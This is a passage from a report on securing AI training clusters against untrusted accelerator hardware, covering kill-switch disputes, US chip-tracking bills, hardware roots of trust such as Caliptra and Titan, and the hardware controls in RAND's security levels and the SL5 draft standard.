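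A vendor may not need a special circuit to disable its chips remotely. Sharma (2026) explains in the opinion column *'Kill switch'* that remote disabling usually works through software, firmware or licensing controls. A faulty or malicious firmware update could therefore stop a supplier's chips, and owners can limit the damage by installing updates on a few chips first and keeping the old version. Sharma found no widely documented case in which NVIDIA, AMD or Intel had acknowledged remotely disabling chips over an export violation.

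### The dispute over NVIDIA's H20

The best-known accusation concerns the H20, a chip that NVIDIA designed to comply with US limits on exports to China. On 31 July 2025, the Cyberspace Administration of China summoned the company to explain alleged back-door risks in the chip. The regulator cited US proposals to track exported chips and claims by unnamed US experts that NVIDIA's tracking and remote shutdown technology was mature, but it published no technical evidence. NVIDIA denied that its chips contained back doors or kill switches, and its chief security officer, David Reber, argued that building them in would help hackers.

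No public evidence has since shown a kill switch in the H20 or a hidden disabling trojan in any commercial AI accelerator. NVIDIA's denial does not rule out a foundry trojan, because the company may not know about a change made at the factory. The Indian Express' *Nvidia stops shipping AI chips to China as pressure mounts* reports that NVIDIA stopped shipping Hopper-generation chips, which include the H20, to China in November 2026 and did not explain why.

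### US proposals for chip controls

The U.S. Senate's *Chip Security Act* (2025), introduced nearly three months before the H20 dispute, would have required advanced AI chips to have location checks before export. It also called for a study of "methods to modify the functionality" of illegally acquired chips, which critics saw as a step towards a kill switch.

A later version, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), omitted that study from its list. The Commerce Department could choose among on-site audits, signed statements from reliable companies, location checks using network signals and other methods. The amendment would neither direct the department to require a "kill switch or geofencing mechanism" nor forbid vendors from adding one. It would exempt chips in the United States, network switch chips and companies that only manufacture other firms'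 designs.

Congress had not passed the measure by early December 2026. Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* reports that the last committee chair whose approval was needed had agreed to include it in the annual defence bill, after minimal changes. The same week, NVIDIA announced that AI cloud companies outside the US would have to use its Fleet Intelligence software, which can track where chips are.

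The semiconductor industry's trade association had called such chip tracking "potentially infeasible", but Representative Bill Foster, one of the bill's sponsors, said NVIDIA staff had privately told him they could do it (Newsroom America, *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts*, 2026). A separate proposal would let the Department of Homeland Security order the shutdown of powerful AI models, rather than chips (James, *Kill switches for most powerful AI models proposed by Bipartisan bill*, 2026).

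Location checks could conflict with an air gap. In the network method, a trusted server sends the chip a signal and times the reply. If the reply arrives within 10 milliseconds, the chip must be within 1,500 kilometres of the server, because no signal travels faster than light. An air-gapped cluster could not reply. Under the House text, a cluster in the United States would be exempt, but one abroad would need the Commerce Department to accept audits or signed statements instead.

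## What can an independent root of trust prove when the accelerator is suspect?

Location checks, licence renewals and signed firmware updates all require a chip to prove its identity, or the code it runs, to an outside party. A root of trust, a small chip or circuit whose keys and code the rest of the system relies on, supplies that proof. The proof covers firmware and keys but not the accelerator's circuits, so an owner who suspects the accelerators needs to know what a root of trust from another supplier could add.

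### From a factory secret to a signed report

Secure boot makes a chip run only firmware that carries an approved signature. Attestation tells an outsider which firmware the chip started with. CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra*, published by an industry group for open-source chip designs, specifies a root of trust that designers can build into processors, accelerators and network chips. It combines secure boot and attestation in these steps:

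1. In the factory, the maker burns a random secret into the chip's fuses in scrambled form. Caliptra derives a key pair from the secret, and the vendor signs a certificate for the public key. This is the chip's factory identity.
2. At every cold start, the hardware unscrambles the secret, derives the keys again and erases the secret. Software can use the keys but cannot read them.
3. Code fixed permanently in the chip loads the first piece of firmware and checks its signatures. The specification calls for one from the vendor and one from the owner.
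4. The same code computes a hash of the firmware and derives a new secret, $s_{i+1} = \mathrm{HMAC}(s_i, h_{i+1})$. HMAC is a standard function that mixes a key with a message, and $h_{i+1}$ covers the firmware and settings such as whether debugging is unlocked. The new secret produces a new key pair.
5. The old key signs a certificate that lists the hashes and names the new key. The firmware then takes over without ever receiving the old secret, and repeats the process for the next piece.
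6. An outside verifier sends a random number, which prevents anyone from reusing an old report. The chip signs a report that contains this number and the hashes.
7. The verifier follows the certificates back to the vendor and compares the hashes with a list of approved values.

If an attacker changed one bit of the firmware, step 4 would produce a different key, and the certificate would contain a hash that is not on the verifier's list.

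Most of an accelerator's firmware is not part of Caliptra, which has two modes for handling it. In the simpler mode, the rest of the chip hashes its own firmware and sends Caliptra the results. In the newer mode, Caliptra receives the main firmware and checks it directly.

### Inside the accelerator or beside it

Google's Titan is a separate chip on the circuit board. According to Google Cloud's *Titanium hardware security architecture at Google*, it sits between the memory chip that stores a machine's startup firmware (the boot flash) and the parts that read it, including the host CPU and the management controller. Google Cloud's *Titan hardware chip* explains that Titan loads its own verified firmware, then checks the signature on the flash contents. It blocks the processor's access to the flash during the check and releases the processor from reset only afterwards.

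Microsoft's Project Cerberus works in much the same way. OpenTitan, which Google and partners announced in 2019, is an open-source design for a separate chip of this kind.

| | Caliptra | Titan, OpenTitan and Cerberus |
|---|---|---|
| Location | On the same die as the processor or accelerator | A separate chip on the board |
| Manufacturer | The foundry that makes the host chip | Possibly an unrelated factory |
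| Evidence about firmware | Hashes taken inside the chip | Contents of the flash before the host reads them |
| Power over the host | Can refuse to start unapproved firmware | Can hold the host in reset |
| Main weakness | One foundry attack can reach both the accelerator and its root of trust | Somebody with access to the board can tamper with its connections |

The industry moved towards built-in roots of trust partly because a separate chip can be bypassed. CHIPS Alliance warns that a reasonably skilled person could do this by inserting a device on the wires between the flash and the processor. Petrie and Aarne, whose guarantee processor could also be either separate or built in, add that if the accelerator and its security part are made from the same masks, a thief cannot divert accelerators before the security part is added. But an owner who distrusts the foundry has reason to worry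 about shared masks, because the foundry could tamper with both parts.

A laboratory that controls its own building has more to fear from tampering at a factory it never sees than from someone rewiring a board, so it would gain more from a separate root-of-trust chip than a customer renting machines would. It can also use both a separate and a built-in root of trust, as Google does. Google Cloud lists Caliptra for each silicon package and Titan for the board. Thiergart and colleagues ask for a built-in root of trust in their SL5 draft.

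### Versions and products

AMD, Google, Microsoft and NVIDIA founded Caliptra. CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra* (2025), a set of project slides, dates version 1.0 to February 2024, 1.1 to September 2024 and 2.0 to April 2025. In October 2025 the group announced version 2.1, with better key management for storage drives and encryption meant to resist future quantum computers (CHIPS Alliance, 2025). By August 2026 its members were testing parts of version 2.2 (CHIPS Alliance, 2026).

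A company can be a member of the Caliptra project without including the design in its accelerators. Google has made the clearest commitment. It told Dark Reading, for *Chip Giants Finalize Spec to Bake Security Into Silicon*, that it was building Caliptra into its own chips and working with suppliers of CPUs, GPUs, DPUs and other parts to include it. Axiado, which sells a control and security chip for servers, also says its product includes Caliptra.

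Google uses its own chip, Titan, in its data centres. OpenTitan reached production in 2025, when the chip company Nuvoton began making it, initially for Chromebooks. Rajwade (2026) reports in *Silicon-Level Sovereignty* that Microsoft uses Cerberus in Azure Boost, the hardware that takes over networking and storage work from its cloud servers.

According to *Azure Secure Hardware Architecture* (Kelly, 2025), Microsoft also put a second security chip, the Azure Integrated HSM, in every new Azure server in 2025. The chip stores and uses keys inside the server, and a separate control module acts as the root of trust for the whole machine.

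### What a valid report leaves out

A valid signature on a GPU's attestation report proves only that somebody with the device's private key signed it. The hashes in the report show which firmware the signer claims to have loaded. Rajwade, an architect at Google Cloud, goes further, writing that an operator who checks the report is "verifying it with math" instead of guessing whether a model is safe, and that a single differing bit would stop the workload.

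If a foundry gave every accelerator in the example cluster a trojan that corrupts one matrix multiplication in a billion, all 100,000 would still pass attestation. The firmware would be genuine, so every hash would match, and nothing in the attestation report depends on the circuits that multiply the matrices.

A foundry could also alter an accelerator so that it runs malicious firmware but still returns the approved hash, which is only 48 bytes long and usually not secret. CHIPS Alliance lists false measurements from the surrounding chip among the threats to Caliptra but gives no defence against them. Caliptra's newer mode would prevent this for the firmware it checks directly, but only if the foundry had not altered Caliptra as well.

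Somebody in the factory could also copy the secrets. At 48 bytes each, the secrets of all 100,000 accelerators would fit in less than 5 megabytes, and anyone who had them could sign reports without any of the chips. Caliptra's scrambling is meant to prevent this, but the scrambling key appears to be part of the circuit design and shared by a whole class of chips, so a foundry that holds the layout could probably recover it.

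Caliptra gives the owner partial protection against theft of the chip's factory secret. The chip has two spare 16-byte slots that the owner can fill with fresh random data after delivery. At the next restart, Caliptra derives a new identity that depends on this data, so a thief who copied only the factory secret cannot reproduce it. The factory identity can never change, and its certificate stays valid until the end of the year 9999.

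The factory key certifies the new identity, and someone who stole secrets at the factory may hold that key, so CHIPS Alliance says that owners should not rely on it alone when registering the identity. A laboratory could connect each accelerator directly to a registration machine in its own building, record the 100,000 new public keys, and from then on accept only those keys. This would stop someone who stole secrets at the factory, but a trojan could still read the new data and leak it, since its 32 bytes would fit under any workable cap on outbound traffic.

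### Reviewing an open design

Anyone can read Caliptra's circuit design, firmware and tests. Microsoft hired NCC Group to review version 0.9 (*Caliptra Security Assessment*, 2023), and independent firms also use mathematical methods to check releases, according to the Microsoft blog post *Caliptra 2.1* (Bryankel, 2025). Reviews like these can find mistakes and make it harder for an insider to hide a trojan in the published design.

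Open-source roots of trust cannot show that a foundry made the chip as designed. Caliptra's specification excludes attacks that involve opening the chip, as well as the later stages in which each company turns the design into a physical layout. Someone who strips a finished chip layer by layer can compare it with the public logic, which is an advantage over a closed design, but the layout usually stays confidential.

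The review also covers only a tiny part of an accelerator. Kelly gives Caliptra's size as about 1.64 million logic gates. At four transistors per gate, and excluding its memory, that is about 0.003% of the 208 billion transistors in an NVIDIA Blackwell GPU, and the rest of the GPU is still closed.

Bryankel argues that when many vendors use the same root of trust, the industry can concentrate its effort on making one design secure. CHIPS Alliance therefore intends companies to use the reference code unmodified. This probably helps with accidental flaws, since more people check the same design. But it reduces dissimilar redundancy, because a flaw in the published design would affect the accelerators, CPUs and network cards that contain it. An attacker at a shared foundry could also study the public design and look for it in several companies' chips, although each company lays it out differently.

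CHIPS Alliance (2026) describes a proposal, led by engineers at Marvell and Altera, to make Caliptra the only source of encryption keys for the circuits inside a chip, including those that encrypt its links. This would replace a collection of improvised key sources with one well-reviewed source, but a trojan in Caliptra could then expose every key.

### Relying on one attestation key

In October 2025, researchers at Georgia Tech, Purdue University and the security company Synkhronix published an attack called TEE.fail. They built a device for less than $1,000 that records the traffic between a server's processor and its memory. The memory encryption always produced the same ciphertext for the same data at the same address, and the researchers used these repetitions to recover secret keys, in some cases including the attestation keys of fully updated machines. They also showed that an attacker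 with such a key could defeat NVIDIA's GPU confidential computing, which relies partly on the CPU's attestation report.

The attackers needed physical access to only one machine, which could be their own. If a cluster accepts every report that leads back to a genuine vendor certificate, a key taken from that machine could let an impostor join and receive the keys to the other accelerators' traffic. A foundry that copied keys during manufacturing would not need the memory device.

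The owner can limit this risk by keeping a list of registered keys, since a stolen key that is not on the list is useless. Stealing a listed key lets the thief impersonate one accelerator in the cluster, though the owner might notice the same identity in two locations.

The owner could also ask for two signatures on each random number, one from the accelerator's built-in root of trust and one from a separate chip on the same board. The keys should come from different suppliers and lead back to different certificates, so that a thief would have to steal both keys. Two valid signatures would still not show that the accelerator's arithmetic is correct.

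Most verifiers depend on the chip vendor for certificates too. NVIDIA provides its device certificates through a public web service, so an air-gapped cluster would have to bring in copies. CHIPS Alliance (2026) describes a specification, by engineers at Google and AMD, that lets data-centre operators install their own identity certificates on devices. A device proves its existing identity when it requests one, so a thief who had the factory key might be able to request one too.

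### What a separate chip can still do

A separate chip can control when the accelerator runs and some of what it receives, but cannot monitor what happens inside it. The chip can be small and slow, like the outbound limiter described earlier, so an older factory could make it.

| Job for the separate chip | What it prevents or reveals | What a hostile accelerator can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Holding keys | Keeps saved weights unreadable until the server passes its checks | Leak the weights after it receives them |
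| Keeping a log | Shows which firmware each machine was given, and when | Run something else, or misbehave with the approved firmware |
| Controlling power, reset or links | Removes an accelerator that fails a check | Do harm until a check catches it |
| Requiring two signatures | Blocks firmware that the owner has not approved | Use a trojan that needs no new firmware |

The safest keys to keep on an independent root of trust are those the accelerator never needs, such as the keys that sign the log or approve firmware. Microsoft says in *Enforcing trust and transparency* that keys in its Azure Integrated HSM never appear in the server's memory, even while in use. It has published the chip's firmware and an audit report.

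Each log entry can include a hash of the entry before it, so nobody can change an old record undetected without altering every later one. If the chip wrote 100 bytes a day for each accelerator in the example cluster, the records would total only about 10 megabytes a day. They would help an investigator see whether wrong results began after a particular firmware update.

Petrie and Aarne suggest a more ambitious monitor that would plug into an unused PCIe slot and read the accelerator's memory directly. A laboratory could use it to check that the weights in memory match the expected ones. However, the accelerator could return false data, and on NVIDIA's GPUs the monitor would work only with confidential computing turned off.

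Control of the electrical supply is the strongest of the four powers. Google connected Titan to its boards' power and reset logic, and Cadence reports that Titan can freeze or reset a system when it detects tampering. A controller could also hold an accelerator in reset after a random re-run exposed a wrong result. A separate chip can control network links too. In its Vera Rubin racks, NVIDIA uses a BlueField-4 DPU to manage the GPU cluster's network cards over dedicated connections. NVIDIA makes both the DPU and the network cards, so an owner who distrusts the company gains little.

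A controller that can switch off accelerators is a target for anyone who wants to stop the cluster, so the earlier case for splitting orders between two suppliers applies to controllers too. The owner also has to decide whether an accelerator keeps running when its controller breaks. Cutting the accelerator off protects better against theft but makes a shutdown easier to cause.

Requiring two signatures mainly protects against a dishonest or hacked vendor. In Petrie and Aarne's design, a set number of named parties must approve each update. They warn that an attacker with physical access can disturb a chip's power supply while it checks a signature, so that a forged one passes. If a separate chip checked the firmware first, the attacker would have to defeat both checks.

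The second signature could also block instructions to a hardware trojan, since a firmware update is a convenient way to send them. This works only if the owner can tell what an update contains, and an owner who signs a compiled program without its source code is approving something that nobody outside the vendor has read.

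## What do the proposals for the highest security levels say about untrusted silicon?

A laboratory that wants to defend its cluster against the most capable states can start from published proposals instead of writing its own list of protections. Most of the hardware measures in these proposals are meant to keep attackers away from trustworthy accelerators. These measures do much less to protect an owner whose accelerators already contained a trojan when they left the factory.

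### Hardware measures in RAND's five levels

RAND (2024) defined the five security levels, each corresponding to a class of attacker, in *Securing AI Model Weights*, which draws on interviews with 32 experts from government, the security industry and AI companies. The top class is an operation comparable to 1,000 people with skills years ahead of public knowledge, working for years with a budget of up to $1 billion. A system reaches SL5, the highest level, if one could plausibly claim that it would stop most such operations. RAND judged in 2024 that nobody could yet reach SL5 and that doing so would probably require help from the national security community.

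The report covers only the theft of model weights. It leaves out attacks that damage a model or make it unavailable, so its measures do not address corrupted results or disabled chips.

Each level adds to the ones below it, and the demands on hardware suppliers become stricter:

- At SL3, the laboratory buys from reputable, independent providers whose security it has reviewed.
- At SL4, auditors examine the source code of all hardware and confirm that it is secure. RAND calls network cards and GPUs a particularly large gap.
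- At SL5, the laboratory develops hardware itself or buys it from a short list recommended by highly reliable sources, such as the national security community. Engineers also formally verify the key components, which means proving mathematically that a design does what its specification requires.

An attacker at the foundry could get past all of these measures. Audits and proofs check the design, but the attacker changes the masks afterwards. Developing a chip internally does not remove the foundry either. Google designs its own TPUs, for example, but TSMC makes them. A list of approved providers helps only if whoever compiled it also investigated the providers' factories.

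A buyer can also be wrong to trust a supplier. One of RAND's examples is Operation Rubicon, in which the CIA and German intelligence secretly bought Crypto AG, a Swiss maker of cipher machines, and gained access to classified information from dozens of countries over many decades.

The report's most useful idea for an owner who distrusts the chips may be its rule on independent layers. RAND asks for two layers of defence at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5, and each must hold even if all the others have failed. Layers that run on the same accelerator do not meet this test. If each of eight layers has an independent 10% chance of failing, the chance that all eight fail is one in 100 million. Adding a 0.5% chance of a foundry attack that defeats four of them at once (for example link encryption, memory isolation, code checks and attestation) makes this about 50 times more likely, or roughly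 one in two million.

RAND expects training to run on a completely isolated network, with a cap of 50 gigabytes a month on everything that leaves. This is its strongest protection against a leaking accelerator, and it limits tampered and untampered accelerators equally.

### The SL5 draft standard

The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group founded in March 2025, is turning RAND's top security level, SL5, into a standard. Version 0.1 of the standard, published in March 2026, is the draft by Thiergart and colleagues that earlier sections drew on. The group wants laboratories to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to put it into effect within six months of deciding to.

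The draft is an overlay on SP 800-53, NIST's catalogue of security controls. Each entry repeats NIST's wording, often with blanks for an organisation to fill in, and adds guidance for SL5. Version 0.1 covers only measures that take years to prepare, and a later version will add the ordinary controls that high-security government systems already use.

Unlike RAND's report, the draft also aims to prevent sabotage and outages, so corrupted results are within its scope. In their guidance on SR-9(1), which concerns tampering throughout a product's life, Thiergart and colleagues warn that an attacker who can modify a chip during manufacturing can install "hardware backdoors that bypass all other security mechanisms".

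The table lists the controls that bear most directly on accelerators.

| Control | What the draft asks for | How a foundry attacker could defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| Link encryption, SC-8(1) | Accelerators encrypt everything they send to each other | The trojan leaks the keys or makes them predictable |
| Key storage, SC-28(3) | A secure element holds keys that the host cannot read | The factory copies the identity keys it installs |
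| Memory isolation, SC-49 | The accelerator blocks the host from sensitive memory | The trojan works where the host cannot look |
| Firmware protection, SI-7(10) | The accelerator accepts only firmware signed by its manufacturer | The trojan needs no new firmware |
| Code signing, SI-7(15) | The accelerator checks the signature on all code it runs | The trojan corrupts the results of approved code |
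| Acceptance tests, SR-5(2) | The laboratory tests the security features of sample chips | The features work normally during the test |
| Inspection, SR-10 | Inspectors use X-rays, material analysis and electrical tests | The change is too small to see or has a rare trigger |
| Anti-tamper measures, SR-9(1) | Vendors protect chips during design, manufacturing and integration | The attacker works inside the factory that applies them |

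Link encryption, key storage, memory isolation, firmware protection and code signing all depend on the accelerator to enforce them. When data arrives, for example, the draft requires the accelerator to cut off the host's access to accelerator memory before decrypting anything, and to encrypt the results before restoring access. This sequence stops a hacked host from reading the weights while they are unencrypted, but a tampered accelerator could ignore it and the host could not tell.

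The draft shifts trust from the host to the accelerator. Thiergart and colleagues cite Ascend-CC, a 2024 research design that removes the host CPU from the trusted computing base, as a promising approach. This shift makes sense if the main threat is malicious software on the host, which is far easier to plant than a hardware trojan. But it rules out the separate memory monitor described in the previous section, because the monitor needs outside access.

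The draft's firmware rule also gives the vendor a great deal of power. It requires a signature made with keys that the manufacturer installed but, unlike Caliptra's specification, does not require a second signature from the owner. A thief who obtained the vendor's signing key could sign firmware that every accelerator of that model would accept. RAND notes that several groups of attackers used keys stolen from Microsoft to sign hundreds of malicious programs.

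The acceptance tests check that a sample of accelerators blocks access by the host, produces valid attestations and rejects unsigned firmware. If an attacker had tampered with one accelerator in every hundred, a random sample of 300 would have a 95% chance of including at least one tampered chip. That chip would pass, because a trojan that corrupts matrix multiplications or waits for a trigger leaves all three features intact. The tests are still worthwhile, since they would catch a vendor's mistakes and some crude substitutes.

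Inspection under SR-10 is more likely to find a physical change. It would work best against a swapped die or an added component, especially one inserted after the chips left the factory. It is much weaker against the dopant-level trojans described earlier.

### Where the draft requires different suppliers

SC-29, the control on heterogeneity, is the closest the draft comes to dissimilar redundancy. NIST says that diversity protects against common-mode failures, including those caused by supply chain attacks. Thiergart and colleagues apply the control only to the encryptors on links between sites, where they follow the Rule of Two. They count suppliers as different if different companies produce the encryptors, so two suppliers could meet that definition while buying their chips from the same foundry.

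SR-3(1) calls for a diverse supply base more generally, particularly for critical components "where feasible". If the market offers too little choice, the laboratory should reduce the risk in other ways, but the draft does not specify them. The guidance is meant to eliminate single points of failure, and a related control, SA-17, calls for designers to choose parts so that several suppliers remain available. Both would help if one supplier's chips stopped working or became unobtainable, but neither calls for the laboratory to use one supplier's chips to check another's.

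The draft's requirements would apply to the foundry mainly through contracts, because a laboratory buys accelerators from a vendor, and the vendor hires the foundry. Under SR-3(3), the laboratory would require its vendors to pass its security requirements on to their subcontractors. It would also investigate its vendors' suppliers and the companies that supply them, which would help it discover whether two vendors share a foundry. A contract could oblige a foundry to vet its staff and guard its masks, which would make an attack harder. But a foundry with many customers may not accept one buyer's terms, and the laboratory could not confirm from the finished chips that the foundry had kept to them.

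Thiergart and colleagues also mention the US government's Trusted Foundry programme as a possible source of some components. Private companies can use it only as government contractors. If a laboratory gained access, the programme might suit the small chips that limit outbound data or check results.

A laboratory could strengthen these controls without waiting for a new version. The draft lets each organisation decide which components SR-3(1) covers, so a laboratory could name accelerators, network cards and the chips at the cluster's boundary. It could also use SA-20, which allows an organisation to develop critical components itself when the supply chain risk is unacceptable, to justify building its own rate limiter or checking chip.

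### No control requires repeated computation

The draft does not call for running a calculation on two sets of hardware and comparing the results, checking matrix products on a trusted chip, or averaging gradients in a way that tolerates bad inputs. An accelerator that returned slightly wrong numbers could satisfy every control in the table above, even though the draft lists integrity among its goals.

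Thiergart and colleagues devote much more attention to sabotage through data than through chips. They require laboratories to hold all outside data in a separate staging area until it has passed automated screening, with people reviewing whatever the system flags. They compare training data to hardware because both can carry attacks from further up the supply chain. They ask laboratories to assume that some attacks in data will get past the screening and to fund research into better detection, but they propose nothing similar for chips. Both of their open questions on supply chain security concern data screening. Under machine security, they ask whether accelerators with the required features will be available in time, and whether checks on approved code will work for real training and inference.

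One reason for the gap may be that repeated computation looks like a software feature that a laboratory could add later, and the draft leaves such measures for future versions. Waiting would be reasonable if the checks ran on chips the laboratory already owned. But an owner who distrusts the foundry needs chips from elsewhere and has to port the training code to them, and Thiergart and colleagues give hardware procurement as an example of work that must start years ahead.

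### NIST's draft on AI data centres

Guo and Tomlinson's draft for NIST compares AI data centres with supercomputer facilities and identifies threats that are new to AI data centres. The US government's AI Action Plan calls for technical standards for high-security AI data centres, and NIST intends to base them partly on its existing guidance for supercomputers. The draft was open for public comment until 25 September 2026.

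Guo and Tomlinson divide a data centre into four zones: computing, data storage, access for users and outside systems, and management. The zones help the owner control who and what can move between them. The computing zone contains all the accelerators and the networks that join them, so a tampered accelerator would already be inside the most sensitive area.

Guo and Tomlinson's draft leaves supply chain security to a related project, along with staff, buildings, power and cooling. This division is reasonable, but the draft cannot yet guide a laboratory on buying or checking chips. It treats faulty hardware as a reliability problem. In the largest clusters, it notes, hardware fails daily and sometimes hourly, and one failed node can halt a training run lasting several weeks. It describes software that saves progress and bypasses the failed parts without compromising the security or integrity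 of the job. An owner could use the same software to remove an accelerator that had failed a random re-run, if the related project called for such re-runs.

### The case for stopping cheaper attacks first

Foundry tampering ranks low in these proposals for good reasons. An attacker normally chooses the easiest route, and stealing weights has usually been possible without tampering with a chip. RAND asked its experts to rate how likely different attacks were to succeed against an ordinary technology company with only basic security. A score of 1 means a chance of up to 20%, 2 means 20% to 40%, and 5 means more than 80%.

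| Attack | Criminal groups and insiders | Leading state hackers, standard operation | Most capable states, top priority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tricking staff into giving access | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Finding a less secure copy of the data | 3 | 5 | 5 |
| Bribing or recruiting staff | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| Getting an agent hired | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| Planting a backdoor in an access-control product | 1 | 2 | 2 |

The backdoor row is about products that control logins and encryption, so it is only a rough guide to hardware trojans. The experts also disagreed widely about supply chain attacks, a category that covers everything from GPUs to air conditioning. But the table supports the general point that bribing an engineer is more promising than sabotaging a product, even for the most capable states.

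The other reason is that designers have to include memory isolation, link encryption and secure key storage before tapeout, when they send the finished design to the foundry. The draft therefore calls for laboratories to write these features into their purchase contracts while the vendor is still planning the chip. Thiergart and colleagues warn that a laboratory cannot gain influence over a vendor's plans retroactively. A laboratory that wants better accelerators in 2029 has to ask for them now, whatever it decides about the foundry.

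These arguments are weaker at SL5 than at the lower levels. RAND's scores are for a company with basic defences. A laboratory that had reached SL5 would have closed most of the easier routes of attack, making the remaining ones more attractive. RAND also warns that spending more on one type of defence does not make up for a gap in another.

A foundry attack might also cost less than it seems. RAND points out that states reuse a capability once they have built it, so each later operation costs much less than the first. An attacker who had already infiltrated a foundry could target every laboratory that buys from it, though they would still have to alter each chip design separately.

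Long preparation times are another reason to act early on the foundry. Finding a second supplier of accelerators, or persuading a vendor to make a small batch at a second foundry, would probably take as long as adding a security feature to a chip. The draft gives priority to whatever a laboratory cannot arrange at short notice, so by that standard this work belongs in the first version.

### Would developers adopt these measures?

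An obvious objection to all of this is that AI developers would never accept such restrictions while they compete with each other. The draft's measures would make daily work slower and more expensive:

- Researchers could not write and run code interactively in the enclaves that hold the weights.
- At least two people with the highest clearance would have to be present in secure areas at all times, and would escort everybody else.
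- Staff with that clearance would undergo new background checks every 13 months.
- Nobody could hold a video call in these areas.

SA-21 would also require outside developers who work on critical components to go through the laboratory's vetting process. A chip vendor with many customers has little reason to let one of them vet its engineers, and a foundry has even less reason.

RAND's interviews partly support the objection. The experts largely agreed on SL1 and SL2 but disagreed more as the levels rose, and the most controversial measures were those at SL4 and SL5 that would most reduce productivity and collaboration. Some thought the SL3 measures were enough against any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder the most capable states. They also disagreed sharply about limits on outbound data. Some considered these very useful and compatible with normal work, while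 others thought they would be ineffective and severely harm legitimate use.

The Task Force has tried to make the decision easier by asking laboratories to prepare now so that they could adopt SL5 quickly later, without committing them to work that way from the start. Its main use case is a laboratory that automates its AI research and whose best model is worth more for internal work than for sale. Such a laboratory would lose less by cutting the model off from the outside world, and would have much more to lose from a theft. Security staff from frontier laboratories helped to develop the draft, and its acknowledgements include senior security officers at Anthropic and OpenAI. Thiergart and colleagues note that the people listed do not necessarily endorse everything in the draft, and the listing does not commit either company to following the standard.

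The objection applies less to some measures against untrusted chips than to the rest of the draft. The sampled re-runs described earlier, on a second vendor's accelerators, would need a few more chips and a port of the training program, but they would not slow researchers down, require them to have clearances or change how they write code. Buying the main accelerators from two foundries would be much harder, because it depends on what the foundries and vendors are willing to offer.
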